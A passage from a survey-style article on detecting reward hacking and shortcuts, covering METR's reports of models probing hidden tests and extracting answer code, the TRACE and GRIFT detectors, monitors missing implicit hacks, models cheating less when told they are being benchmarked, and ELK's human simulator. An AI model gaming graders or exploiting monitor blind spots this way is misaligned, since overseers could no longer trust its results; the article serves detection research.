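This method doesn't require interpreting a circuit, and it found a difference between groups of networks. But the shortcuts were extreme, because their purpose was to prevent the networks from learning anything useful about the objects. The measurement is also meaningful only in comparison with clean networks of the same design, and training those requires data without the shortcut.

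## Can low reasoning effort expose reward hacking?

METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

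The cheating also made the model's capability hard to measure. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to half. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

Newer models differ widely in how often they reward hack. A tracker from the safety company Gray Swan put the rate at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took planted shortcuts in about 10% of runs. But in one environment, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned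 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Test rates may therefore be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere, which is a good reason to examine individual answers.

The measures in the previous sections mostly describe a network, or the part of it that produces some behaviour. A model that solves some problems honestly and cheats on others uses the same weights for both, so measuring the whole network can't show which answers to distrust. Researchers can measure how much reasoning the model did for each answer. For example, copying an answer that appears in the problem ID takes much less reasoning than solving the problem.

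Often no measurement is needed, because the model writes down what it is doing. Rogero cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the written reasoning. A second AI model, called a monitor, can read the reasoning and flag such cases. But a monitor may miss *implicit* reward hacking, in which the written reasoning looks honest. Wang, Joshi and colleagues, who trained the model that copied problem IDs, developed TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) to detect implicit hacking.

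### Forcing an early answer

TRACE measures how much of its own reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward:

1. Let the model answer a problem normally and save its written reasoning.
2. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
3. At each point, make the model give a final answer immediately.
4. Score these answers with the grader from training and take the average reward. For maths, the researchers sampled five answers at each point. For code, they sampled one program and usually used the share of test cases it passed.
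5. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning the model was allowed to keep, and calculate the area under the curve.

A score near 1 means the model could have earned the reward almost from the start, while a low score means it needed most of its reasoning.

In an invented example, one response solves a maths problem and another copies the answer from the prompt. The table shows the average reward at each cut. We join neighbouring points with straight lines to get the area.

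| | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.325 |
| Copies the answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.975 |

Both responses earn the full reward in the end, so the grader treats them alike.

The threshold for suspicion is the same model's average score before reinforcement learning. At that stage, the model succeeds mainly on the easiest problems, so its score reflects the effort that easy problems take. If the trained model needs even less reasoning for a harder problem, the researchers classify the response as hacking. With a threshold of 0.45, for instance, only the copied answer would be suspicious.

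Lanham and colleagues had already used early answers in 2023 to test whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning, by checking whether the early answer matched the final one. TRACE instead checks the reward the early answer earns, which matters when a faulty grader accepts many answers. If the grader accepts any negative number, a model might answer −3 at one cut and −40 at the next and earn the full reward both times.

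### Four planted loopholes

Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted loopholes in both the prompts and the graders:

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | The correct answer, disguised as a problem ID | Any negative number passes |
| Code | A correct program, with an instruction not to use it | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

They trained small open language models on these tasks with and without the loopholes. After training with the faulty maths grader, one model worked through a counting problem, arrived at 115,200 and then gave −115,200 as its answer. Apart from the minus sign, its reasoning looked ordinary.

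The researchers identified hacks by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one or by grading the response again without the loophole. They labelled a response as hacking if it succeeded only with the loophole.

They compared TRACE with a monitor that judged the full reasoning by a set of written criteria. The monitor had 72 billion weights for maths and 32 billion for code, far more than most of the models it was judging. The researchers scored both methods with F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are correct) and recall (the share of hacks that the method finds):

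F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. If a detector finds 60% of the hacks and 60% of its warnings are correct, its F1 is 0.6.

When every training prompt contained a hint, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0 in maths, and the monitor reached about 0.7. In code, TRACE stayed at about 0.6, while the monitor was below 0.1. The monitor had mostly relied on logical errors in the maths reasoning, but the reasoning for the copied programs looked sound.

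In real training data, a loophole may affect only one source. The researchers therefore also ran one test with hints in about a quarter of the maths problems and another with the faulty grader used for half of them. In both tests, TRACE's score quickly rose above 0.8 once the model began to cheat, and the monitor did worse.

Reasoning length changed in much the same way during training whether or not a model was learning to cheat. But the TRACE score rose sharply for cheating models and stayed flat for honest ones. With a different training algorithm, the honest model's score fell.

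These results are strong for maths and weaker for code, where an F1 of 0.6 implies many missed hacks, many false warnings or both. One small model learned to exploit the "else" loophole without writing any reasoning, so neither method had anything to examine.

The advantage over monitoring also depends on how good the monitor is. Larger monitors did better in the researchers' tests, although one with 72 billion parameters did only slightly better than one with 14 billion. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced a dataset of 517 coding runs that happens to share the name TRACE. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, detected 45% of the hacks in this dataset when it saw one run at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The hacks were different, so these figures can't be compared directly with those of Wang, Joshi and colleagues, but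 they suggest that a better monitor would still miss many hacks.

### Using the scores to find a loophole

TRACE could be especially useful for finding loopholes that the designers did not know about. Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested this on the model that had seen hints in only part of its training data. They split its responses into two groups using only their TRACE scores, then asked a language model to compare the groups. The language model correctly identified the problem IDs as the loophole. It did not find the loophole when the researchers grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead.

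However, the language model's instructions already stated that hacking cases typically had hints at the beginning of the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that the scores sorted the responses well enough for a model to find the pattern when told roughly where to look. It is much weaker evidence that the method can find a loophole nobody suspects.

### Honest answers that come early

A model can also know the answer early because the question is easy. Suppose the model in the example had checked its work after solving the problem, making its reasoning four times as long. The original curve would occupy the first quarter of the graph, and the reward would stay at 1.0 for the rest. The area would rise from 0.325 to about 0.83, well above the threshold, although the solution was just as honest.

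Such early answers are common. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) forced models to answer after each sentence of reasoning on tasks with no planted loopholes. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer in only 32% of cases. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens (words or word fragments) on average. Its choice of which software tool to use hardly ever changed.

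How early a model reaches its answer seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Their forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning on MMLU-Redux, where most questions require recalling facts, but started near chance and improved gradually on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The study also trained probes to predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. On the recall questions, the probes were more accurate at the start of the reasoning for larger models than for smaller ones, so honest early answers may become more common as models improve.

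A high TRACE score would also be normal in forecasting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model that had to answer without reasoning gave its usual answer to 67% of questions, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

TRACE's threshold accounts for some of this. If a task is easy for the model before reinforcement learning, the starting score is already high, and an equally high score later is not suspicious. But a real hack is then harder to detect, because the score can't rise much further. False warnings are more likely if the model legitimately improves in training and knows answers it once had to work out, or if it learns to write more reasoning than it needs. Neither problem appeared in the experiments of Wang, Joshi and colleagues, where the scores of models that did not hack stayed level or fell, but those models were small and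 the problems were hard for them. To correct for overlong reasoning, the researchers suggest taking questions known to have no loopholes and comparing the model's scores on them before and after training.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. On multiple-choice questions and similar tasks, a model can guess from the available answers, so its reasoning matters less. If the starting model already uses hints in the prompt, the threshold will be too high and TRACE will miss hacks. The planted loopholes were also simpler than many real ones. Training a model to keep its TRACE score low could teach it to cheat in ways that the score does not detect.

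### A second test of TRACE

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), Wang, Pham and colleagues tested TRACE again. The two papers share an author, so this is not a fully independent replication. In code, the result was almost the same as before, with an F1 of about 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for the monitor. In maths, TRACE did much worse early in training, before cheating became dominant, with an F1 of at most 0.53, compared with 0.43 for the monitor. This is an important weakness because early warnings are the most useful.

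Another test used multiple-choice logic questions without a planted hint. A response counted as hacking if it chose the right option but GPT-5 judged its reasoning unsound. TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor about 0.4.

Their own method, GRIFT, scored about 0.8 on both code and logic. It calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make a given piece of reasoning more likely, and sorts responses into two groups by the direction of that change. A strong language model then inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the cheating responses. TRACE needs no such inspection, but GRIFT's higher scores suggest that cheating affects a model's computation in ways that early answers do not capture.

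The researchers then used both methods to clean training data. They took a model that had partly learned to cheat, collected its rewarded responses, removed those that looked like hacks and trained it further on the rest. The table shows how many test problems the model then solved. For maths and code, it counts only solutions that did not depend on the hint.

| | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
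| Before further training | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Selection by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Selection by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

TRACE helped a little in maths and logic. In code, it was no better than random selection, and the model ended up worse than before. Even in maths, 29% of the responses TRACE selected failed the test for dependence on the hint, compared with 12% for GRIFT. A score that separates groups of responses fairly well can still let through too many hacks to produce clean training data.

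### Effort across layers

Another way to measure effort is to count the layers a model needs for each token it writes. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) convert each layer's activity into a prediction of the next token and compare it with the last layer's prediction. A token's *settling depth* is the first layer at which the distance between the two predictions falls to a fixed threshold. Tokens that settle only in roughly the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model) are *deep-thinking tokens*. The *deep-thinking ratio* is the share of such tokens in a response.

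Settling depth resembles prediction depth, but prediction depth requires every later layer to agree, while settling depth needs only one layer to come close. Settling depth also applies to each token, not just the answer. In one example, words such as "and" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late.

The researchers tested eight model variants on four sets of difficult maths and science questions. On average, the ratio correlated with accuracy at 0.687, while response length correlated at −0.594, so longer responses tended to be wrong more often. The correlation between the ratio and accuracy was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and question set. But each correlation compared only five groups of responses, which makes large correlations more likely. A simpler measure of the model's confidence also reached a correlation of 0.605.

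This test measured accuracy, not reward hacking. Wang, Joshi and colleagues mention the ratio as a possible alternative to TRACE but do not test it. One encouraging sign is that the answer "13" in the example response emerged at earlier layers once it had appeared in the text, so an answer copied from a prompt might also settle early. However, the ratio is an average over the whole response, so calculations written around a copied answer could raise it and hide the copying.

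### Exploits that take work

TRACE relies on the exploit being easier than the task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues made their hints harder to use by replacing the answer with a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. The more steps the calculation had, the longer the model took to learn the exploit, but it eventually earned almost the full reward in every version.

The monitor caught these harder hints more easily than direct ones because the model wrote the calculation down. TRACE and monitoring may therefore complement each other: TRACE could catch exploits simple enough that the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, and the monitor could catch the rest. However, the researchers reported this comparison only for the monitor, not for TRACE.

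One proposal for complex exploits is to ask the model to finish its reasoning quickly instead of answering at once. If it can finish in a few lines, it probably did not need the rest of its original reasoning. This might work when the model writes a long explanation for a copied answer, but it is less promising for an agent like GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that has to submit an exploit and read the result before it can pass the hidden tests earns no reward if it must answer sooner, so its reward curve could rise as late as an honest agent's.

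A model's TRACE score depends on when it uses an exploit, even an easy one. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of programming problems. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix. An agent that looks up the fix immediately can earn the reward early, so its TRACE score should be high, but the score could be low if the agent first spends an hour trying to solve the problem. Rogero finds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, so some of the worst cases might come after long honest effort.

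## When is the intended solution simpler than the shortcut?

An exploit can take an agent more work than the intended solution. A network may also need fewer bits or smaller weights to encode the intended rule than to encode one that only passes the test. In these cases, a check that flags simple solutions could flag the intended solution and miss the shortcut.

### Memorising can cost more than calculating

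Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. With 113 hours on the dial, 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

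A table of the roughly 3,800 training answers takes about 26,000 bits, because picking one of 113 possible answers takes 6.8 bits. A program that adds two numbers and subtracts 113 when necessary takes one line. The network did not learn that program, but it did replace memorised answers with a compact rule. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, adds the angles for *a* and *b*, and scores each possible answer *c* with waves of the form:

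cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The wave reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. If k is 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network therefore adds waves for five values of k, which reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except these waves from the network's output, its loss fell by 70%.

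During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. Over the next 8,000, the circular rule grew stronger, but loss on unseen sums stayed high. Then the memorised answers faded and accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The researchers attribute this change largely to *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights. Both solutions fit the training sums, but the circular rule did so with smaller weights.

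In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) turned this into a theory with testable predictions. They call a circuit *efficient* if it produces confident answers with small weights. A memorising circuit has to store something for each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. A general circuit already handles new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. The two are equally efficient at some *critical dataset size*.

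The researchers measured memorisation alone by training networks on random labels, which no rule can predict. In these networks, larger datasets required larger weights for the same level of confidence, but this was not true of networks that had learned the general rule.

The theory also predicts that a network will return to memorising if its dataset shrinks. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero, although the networks had seen no new or misleading examples. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay barely affected this critical size. Near it, a few networks settled on a mixture of the two solutions, and one ended with 83% accuracy.

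This is good evidence that the amount of data can determine which solution is simpler. The theory is incomplete, though, because grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay. Each solution's efficiency also varied considerably with the random starting weights.

Weight size and sparsity can favour different solutions. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty that pushes individual weights to zero, none of their networks grokked. They suspect this is because the circular rule uses few waves but needs many neurons for each one. The number of waves also depends on the architecture, so the size of a circuit varies even when the rule is known. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found three to eight waves in one-layer transformers, while a network without attention used about half as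 many waves as there are numbers, which would be 56 on the 113-hour clock.

### Hard-coding the tests

Memorising sums is not a shortcut in the strict sense, because an ordinary test on held-out sums exposes it. But if a grader always uses the same tests, a table of the expected answers will pass.

Suppose a coding model can either write a general program, which takes 2,000 bits, or store the expected answers, which takes 40 bits per test. These figures are invented.

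| Tests | Stored answers | General program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 50 | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 200 | 8,000 bits | 2,000 bits |

Hard-coding is shorter than the intended solution only if there are fewer than 50 tests. With 200 tests, a preference for short solutions would favour the intended one, and a check for suspiciously short solutions would miss the hard-coded one.

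A model could also combine the two. If a 1,200-bit program handles all but eight of the 200 tests, storing the other eight answers brings the total to 1,520 bits. That is shorter than the general program, but not by enough to look suspicious. The combination is shorter as long as there are fewer than 20 exceptions.

Adding tests makes a hard-coded solution longer, but some exploits stay the same length. For example, some of the models METR tested edited the scoring code. If such an edit takes 300 bits, it is shorter than the general program no matter how many tests there are.

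### A pile of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four open models that had no special training in arithmetic and found neither a general procedure nor a table of memorised sums. The lack of a general procedure may be surprising, because language models are trained on many explanations of column addition, a short procedure that children learn and that works for numbers of any length.

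They mostly analyzed Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They isolated a circuit that reproduced 96% of the model's performance on prompts it answered correctly. In each of the 16 middle and late layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough. That makes about 3,200 neurons for each of the four basic operations, though the operations share some of them.

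The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable pattern. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. Each neuron has a small effect, but many of them make the correct answer, 158, more likely, so the model outputs it.

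To check that these patterns mattered, Nikankin and colleagues disabled one type of neuron at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fitted that type's pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and generally fell less on other prompts. The remaining neurons often still produced the right answer.

The method makes mistakes that column arithmetic would not. The sums the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected that the model might lack suitable heuristics for them. The neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support when the model got the sum wrong.

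A check for simplicity would probably not flag this solution, because thousands of overlapping patterns are far more complex than column addition. They are also less reliable. Training does not necessarily replace them with something more compact. In saved copies of Pythia, another of the four models, heuristics produced most of the correct answers both at the earliest stage with good arithmetic and at the end of training.

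This differs from grokking, perhaps because a model can improve gradually by adding heuristics. Varma and colleagues say their explanation of grokking depends on there being no solutions between memorising and the general rule, but a set of heuristics is such an intermediate solution.

The result may not apply to every language model. The four models are old by current standards, and they read several digits as one unit, which makes column arithmetic awkward. Nikankin and colleagues note that models reading one digit at a time might work differently. People also chose the categories of heuristic, so they could have missed a less familiar kind of structure.

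### Shallow but wide

Suppose a model reads a string of 100 zeros and ones and has to report, after each symbol, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The obvious method is to remember "odd" or "even" and switch whenever a one appears. This takes a table with only four entries, one for each combination of state and symbol, but the model has to apply it 100 times in a row.

A transformer with a few layers cannot take 100 sequential steps in a single pass, but it can use attention to count all the ones at once and then look up whether the count is odd. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied solutions of this kind in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. An *automaton* is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one state to another with each input symbol, like the odd-even tracker. They call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly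 than the length of the input.

Counting is much simpler in terms of depth, because it takes one layer instead of 100 steps. But it is more complex in terms of table size, because it needs an entry for every count from 0 to 100. An extreme version that stored the answer for every possible string would also need only a fixed number of layers, but the network would have to be impossibly wide, because there are 2^100 strings.

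A model can often use fewer layers without needing such a huge table. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer of moderate width can imitate any automaton with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. It combines neighbouring steps into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 steps. The result is exactly right for every string of that length, so what they call a shortcut need not be an unintended rule.

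The researchers trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. But on the task of telling whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, accuracy fell when ones were more or less common than in training, and fell sharply on longer strings.

The networks had apparently learned to count the ones and look up the result, and their tables were unreliable for unusual counts. If zeros and ones are equally likely, only about one string in 1,000 has more than 65 ones, so few training strings have such counts. A recurrent network, which updates its state one symbol at a time, made no mistakes in these tests. Neither did a transformer trained to write down each state before working out the next. In this case, the solution with more steps had the simpler and more reliable rule.

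### Simple controllers for walking robots

A simulated humanoid can walk with a simple controller, even though walking looks like it should require a complex one. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear controllers, in which each motor command is just a weighted sum of the sensor readings. These nearly matched neural networks on several standard benchmarks. On the simulated humanoid, the linear controller scored 6,440 and a neural network scored 6,482. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) found linear controllers by trying random changes to the weights and moving towards those that earned more reward. Their humanoid scored over 11,500, the highest score reported at the time.

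These controllers would look suspicious under Dagaev and colleagues' too-good-to-be-true prior, and that suspicion would have been partly right. In the benchmarks, the robots always started in nearly the same position. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a small push could make their simulated walker fall, and it could not get up. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concludes that such benchmarks seem to reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk.

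But the controllers' simplicity was not the cause. Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the training so that robots started in many positions, including lying on the ground, and adjusted the rewards accordingly. A linear controller then learned to get up and move forward, though less efficiently than more expressive ones. A controller with one layer of fixed random features scored best, and it was still simpler than the fully trained neural network it beat.

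Even sensors turned out to be unnecessary for some tasks. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved each joint back and forth along a wave:

target angle = a · sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

Here *a* sets the size of the movement, φ its timing and *b* its centre, while θ(t) advances at one speed when the wave is positive and another when it is negative. All the joints share these two speeds. With about a dozen parameters, these controllers did about as well as PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on five simulated tasks. They did not reach the best scores of SAC, another standard method, whose networks had about 27,000 times as many parameters.

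The researchers then trained both kinds of controller in a simulation of a cat-sized, four-legged robot and tried them on the real one:

| | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Waves | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC had learned to send rapid, jerky commands. These worked in the simulator, which did not model motor behaviour, but they hardly moved the real robot and could have damaged it. The more complex controller therefore relied on an artifact of the simulator.

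The comparison makes the waves look somewhat better than they are. People supplied the idea that legs should swing rhythmically, and a count of adjustable numbers doesn't include that knowledge. A controller without sensors also cannot react to a push. Still, the test on the real robot shows that a very simple solution to a seemingly hard task can be sound.

### Training for a short description

If the intended rule is the shortest one, rewarding short descriptions should help a network learn it. Lan, Geyer and colleagues trained networks to balance accuracy against the network's complexity (*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2021). The tasks included addition and artificial languages such as aⁿbⁿ, in which a run of *a*s must be followed by an equal number of *b*s.

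A network could do well on short strings by learning each permitted length separately, but each additional length would make its description longer. A counter that goes up with each *a* and down with each *b* handles all lengths with a description of fixed size. The networks were often perfectly accurate and small enough for Lan and colleagues to understand. They could also prove that this accuracy holds for inputs of any length, which they could not have shown with any finite test set.

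More common penalties may not have the same effect. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a later experiment on aⁿbⁿ with LSTMs, a standard kind of recurrent network. Penalties on the size of the weights did not lead to the correct rule, even when the network could reach a perfect solution. Of the objectives tested, only description length was lowest at the correct solution. This may be because a large weight can have a short description. For example, 1,000 takes fewer digits to write than 0.48213, but a penalty on size penalizes it far more.

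Even when the correct solution minimises the objective, training may not find it. The earlier method failed on a language with two kinds of nested brackets because of the limits of its search. These tasks also have exact, compact rules, but nobody knows of a comparably short rule for recognising a cow.

### When the exploit requires a model of the grader

Some exploits require almost no knowledge of the grader. For example, if the grader accepts any negative number, the model only needs to know to include a minus sign. Misleading a person seems to require much more knowledge, including some idea of what that person will notice and believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers whether this extra complexity could be used to favour honest answers.

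They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the *predictor*, forecasts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the *reporter*, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to check. Two very different reporters could answer all of these correctly:

- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
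- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe.

If a thief makes the camera show a fake image, the direct translator reports the theft. The human simulator says that the diamond is safe, because that is what a person watching would think. The fake image corresponds to the star in the wrong corner in the stars and moons example, but people cannot label it correctly because the video fools them too.

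A penalty on complexity initially seems promising because it could favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator needs a complete model of how people draw conclusions, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. That dictionary can be even shorter if the reporter has to answer only one narrow type of question.

But the length of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the room in terms of atoms, the rule for recognising a diamond among them could be very long. The dictionary has no obvious limit to its length as predictors grow, while the model of a person stays the same size. For a sufficiently large and unfamiliar predictor, the human simulator would be the simpler reporter.

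Penalising computation instead of complexity may work better. The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning from the video. This would reverse the usual warning, because the honest answer would take less computation. But the advantage disappears if human reasoning about the training questions is easy to imitate. Christiano and colleagues consider this objection less decisive and leave open whether harder training questions could overcome it.

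Errors in the labels also favour the human simulator, because it can reproduce people's mistakes. Suppose that people get 1% of yes-or-no questions wrong and the simulator predicts exactly which ones. The direct translator then needs about 0.08 more bits per label to account for the errors. If its description is 100,000 bits shorter than the simulator's, these extra bits cancel that advantage after about 1.2 million labels.

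A human simulator could add less complexity if the AI system already has a model of people. In Christiano and colleagues' set-up, the reporter shares most of the predictor's computation, so a complexity penalty would apply mainly to what the reporter adds. A predictor trained on human language and behaviour probably already represents what people believe, because this helps it predict what they will say and do. A human simulator could use that representation instead of building its own.

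The direct translator could benefit in the same way. If the predictor already has a clear representation of where the diamond is, the reporter only needs to find it. One reporter might then add 300 bits and the other 400. Which one is shorter could depend on minor details of how the predictor stores information, so the penalty would have little to do with honesty.

Testing whether a reporter contains a useful model of people might not help either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* point out that a human simulator could be obfuscated so that it does badly on such tests. If plain human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation, the obfuscated version would be too.

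### What makes the shortcut simpler

These cases differ mainly in which costs grow and which stay fixed. If the intended rule makes no errors on the training labels, a shortcut has the shorter total description when:

s + c · m + e · N < g

Here the fixed part of the shortcut takes *s* bits, each case it has to handle separately takes another *c* bits, and there are *m* such cases. As in Marty and colleagues' formula, the shortcut also needs *e* extra bits for each of the N training labels. The intended rule takes *g* bits. Both *s* and *g* include only what the model has to add to what it has already learned.

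A shortcut is therefore most likely to be simpler under these conditions:

- **One regularity covers almost everything.** The location rule for stars and moons and an edit to the scoring code have no cost per case. Stored answers do, as does Marty and colleagues' watermark rule.
- **The regularity rarely fails in training.** Its errors then add few bits.
- **The intended rule is expensive for this particular model.** A small transformer can learn a compact rule for modular addition, but probably not for recognising cows.
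- **The model already has what the exploit requires.** Predicting a human grader is expensive for a model that knows nothing about people, but may cost very little for one trained on their writing.

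## How much does a simplicity warning prove, and how is it checked?

A shortcut can be simpler or more complex than the intended solution, so a warning based on simplicity will sometimes be wrong. How much the warning proves depends on how often such warnings are wrong and how common shortcuts are.

### From a warning to a probability

Suppose 10% of the models trained for some task rely on a shortcut, and a simplicity test flags 80% of them. Suppose the test also flags 15% of the sound models, because their solutions happen to be simple.

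Out of 1,000 models, 100 rely on a shortcut, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 135 of the 900 sound models. A flagged model therefore has a 37% chance (80/215) of relying on a shortcut. That is well above the 10% rate among all the models, but a flagged model is still more likely to be sound. Of the 785 models that pass the test, 20 rely on a shortcut, or about 2.5%.

The same calculation is shorter with odds:

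odds after the warning = odds before × (share of shortcut models flagged / share of sound models flagged)

In this example, the odds before the warning are 1 to 9, and the ratio is 80/15, or about 5.3. The table shows how the result changes with other invented figures.

| | Models with a shortcut | Shortcut models flagged | Sound models flagged | Probability of a shortcut after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
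| First example | 10% | 80% | 15% | 37% |
| Shortcuts are rare | 1% | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Shortcuts are common | 50% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| Easy task | 10% | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Very hard task | 10% | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| Complex shortcuts | 10% | 20% | 15% | 13% |

A warning means little when the task is easy, because many sound solutions are simple, or when the available shortcuts are complex, because the test misses most of them.

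Real base rates vary at least as much as those in the table. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and about 30% on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. With the error rates from the first example, about 4% of warnings would be correct on the first set and about 70% on the second. METR's own methods for finding suspicious runs also had very high false-positive rates, so its staff used them only to choose which runs to read.

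A second warning from a different measure would help most if the two measures' errors were unrelated. In that case, two warnings with the ratio above would raise the probability from 10% to 76%. But an easy task can make a sound solution look simple by several measures at once, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

The experiments described so far give little basis for estimating real error rates, because most used planted shortcuts that were easy to learn. A test that finds those may do worse on artifacts that occur naturally.

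### Simple compared with what?

The number of false alarms also depends on the reference used for comparison. The closest comparison is a twin, a network with the same design and training procedure but trained on data without the artifact. This comparison assumes that removing the artifact did not also change how hard the task is. Anyone who can remove the artifact already knows what it is and could test for it directly. Wang, Joshi and colleagues did not use a twin as the reference for TRACE because researchers can't rely on having one in practice.

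TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, found a partial substitute. Its *Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes training several "student" networks to imitate a suspect network, then comparing them with it statistically. Networks with a planted trigger differed from their students. This may not work for natural shortcuts, because a student trained on ordinary images of stars and moons would probably copy the location rule too.

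Developers can more easily compare a model with an earlier copy of itself, as TRACE does. This works only if the earlier copy did not use the shortcut and legitimate progress has not made the solution look simpler. If the model learned the shortcut in its first pass through the data, there may be no useful earlier copy. Outsiders often can't make this comparison because they have only the finished model.

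A separate, weaker model can serve as the reference if it can use the shortcut but can't do the intended task, though such a model is hard to choose.

Comparing classes within one model requires no second model, but it assumes that most classes are sound and about equally hard. If the artifact affects every class, as with the stars and moons, none will stand out.

Interpreting the early-layer peaks in X-ray models relies on human judgement of how hard the task is. This judgement is always available, but people and networks may find different things hard. It is most convincing in extreme cases, such as an agent that passes a test without doing anything.

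### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compares the classes within one model to find planted triggers. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats such triggers as shortcuts introduced on purpose.

If a small patch is enough to make a network give any image the label "stop sign", it takes an unusually small change to force that label. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest such change for each label in turn. It describes a change by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

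x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label, the method searches for the m and Δ that minimise:

loss for the chosen label + λ Σ m

The second term penalises the size of the change, which is the sum of the mask values. The researchers adjusted the term's strength, λ, during the search so that the change still worked on more than 99% of images.

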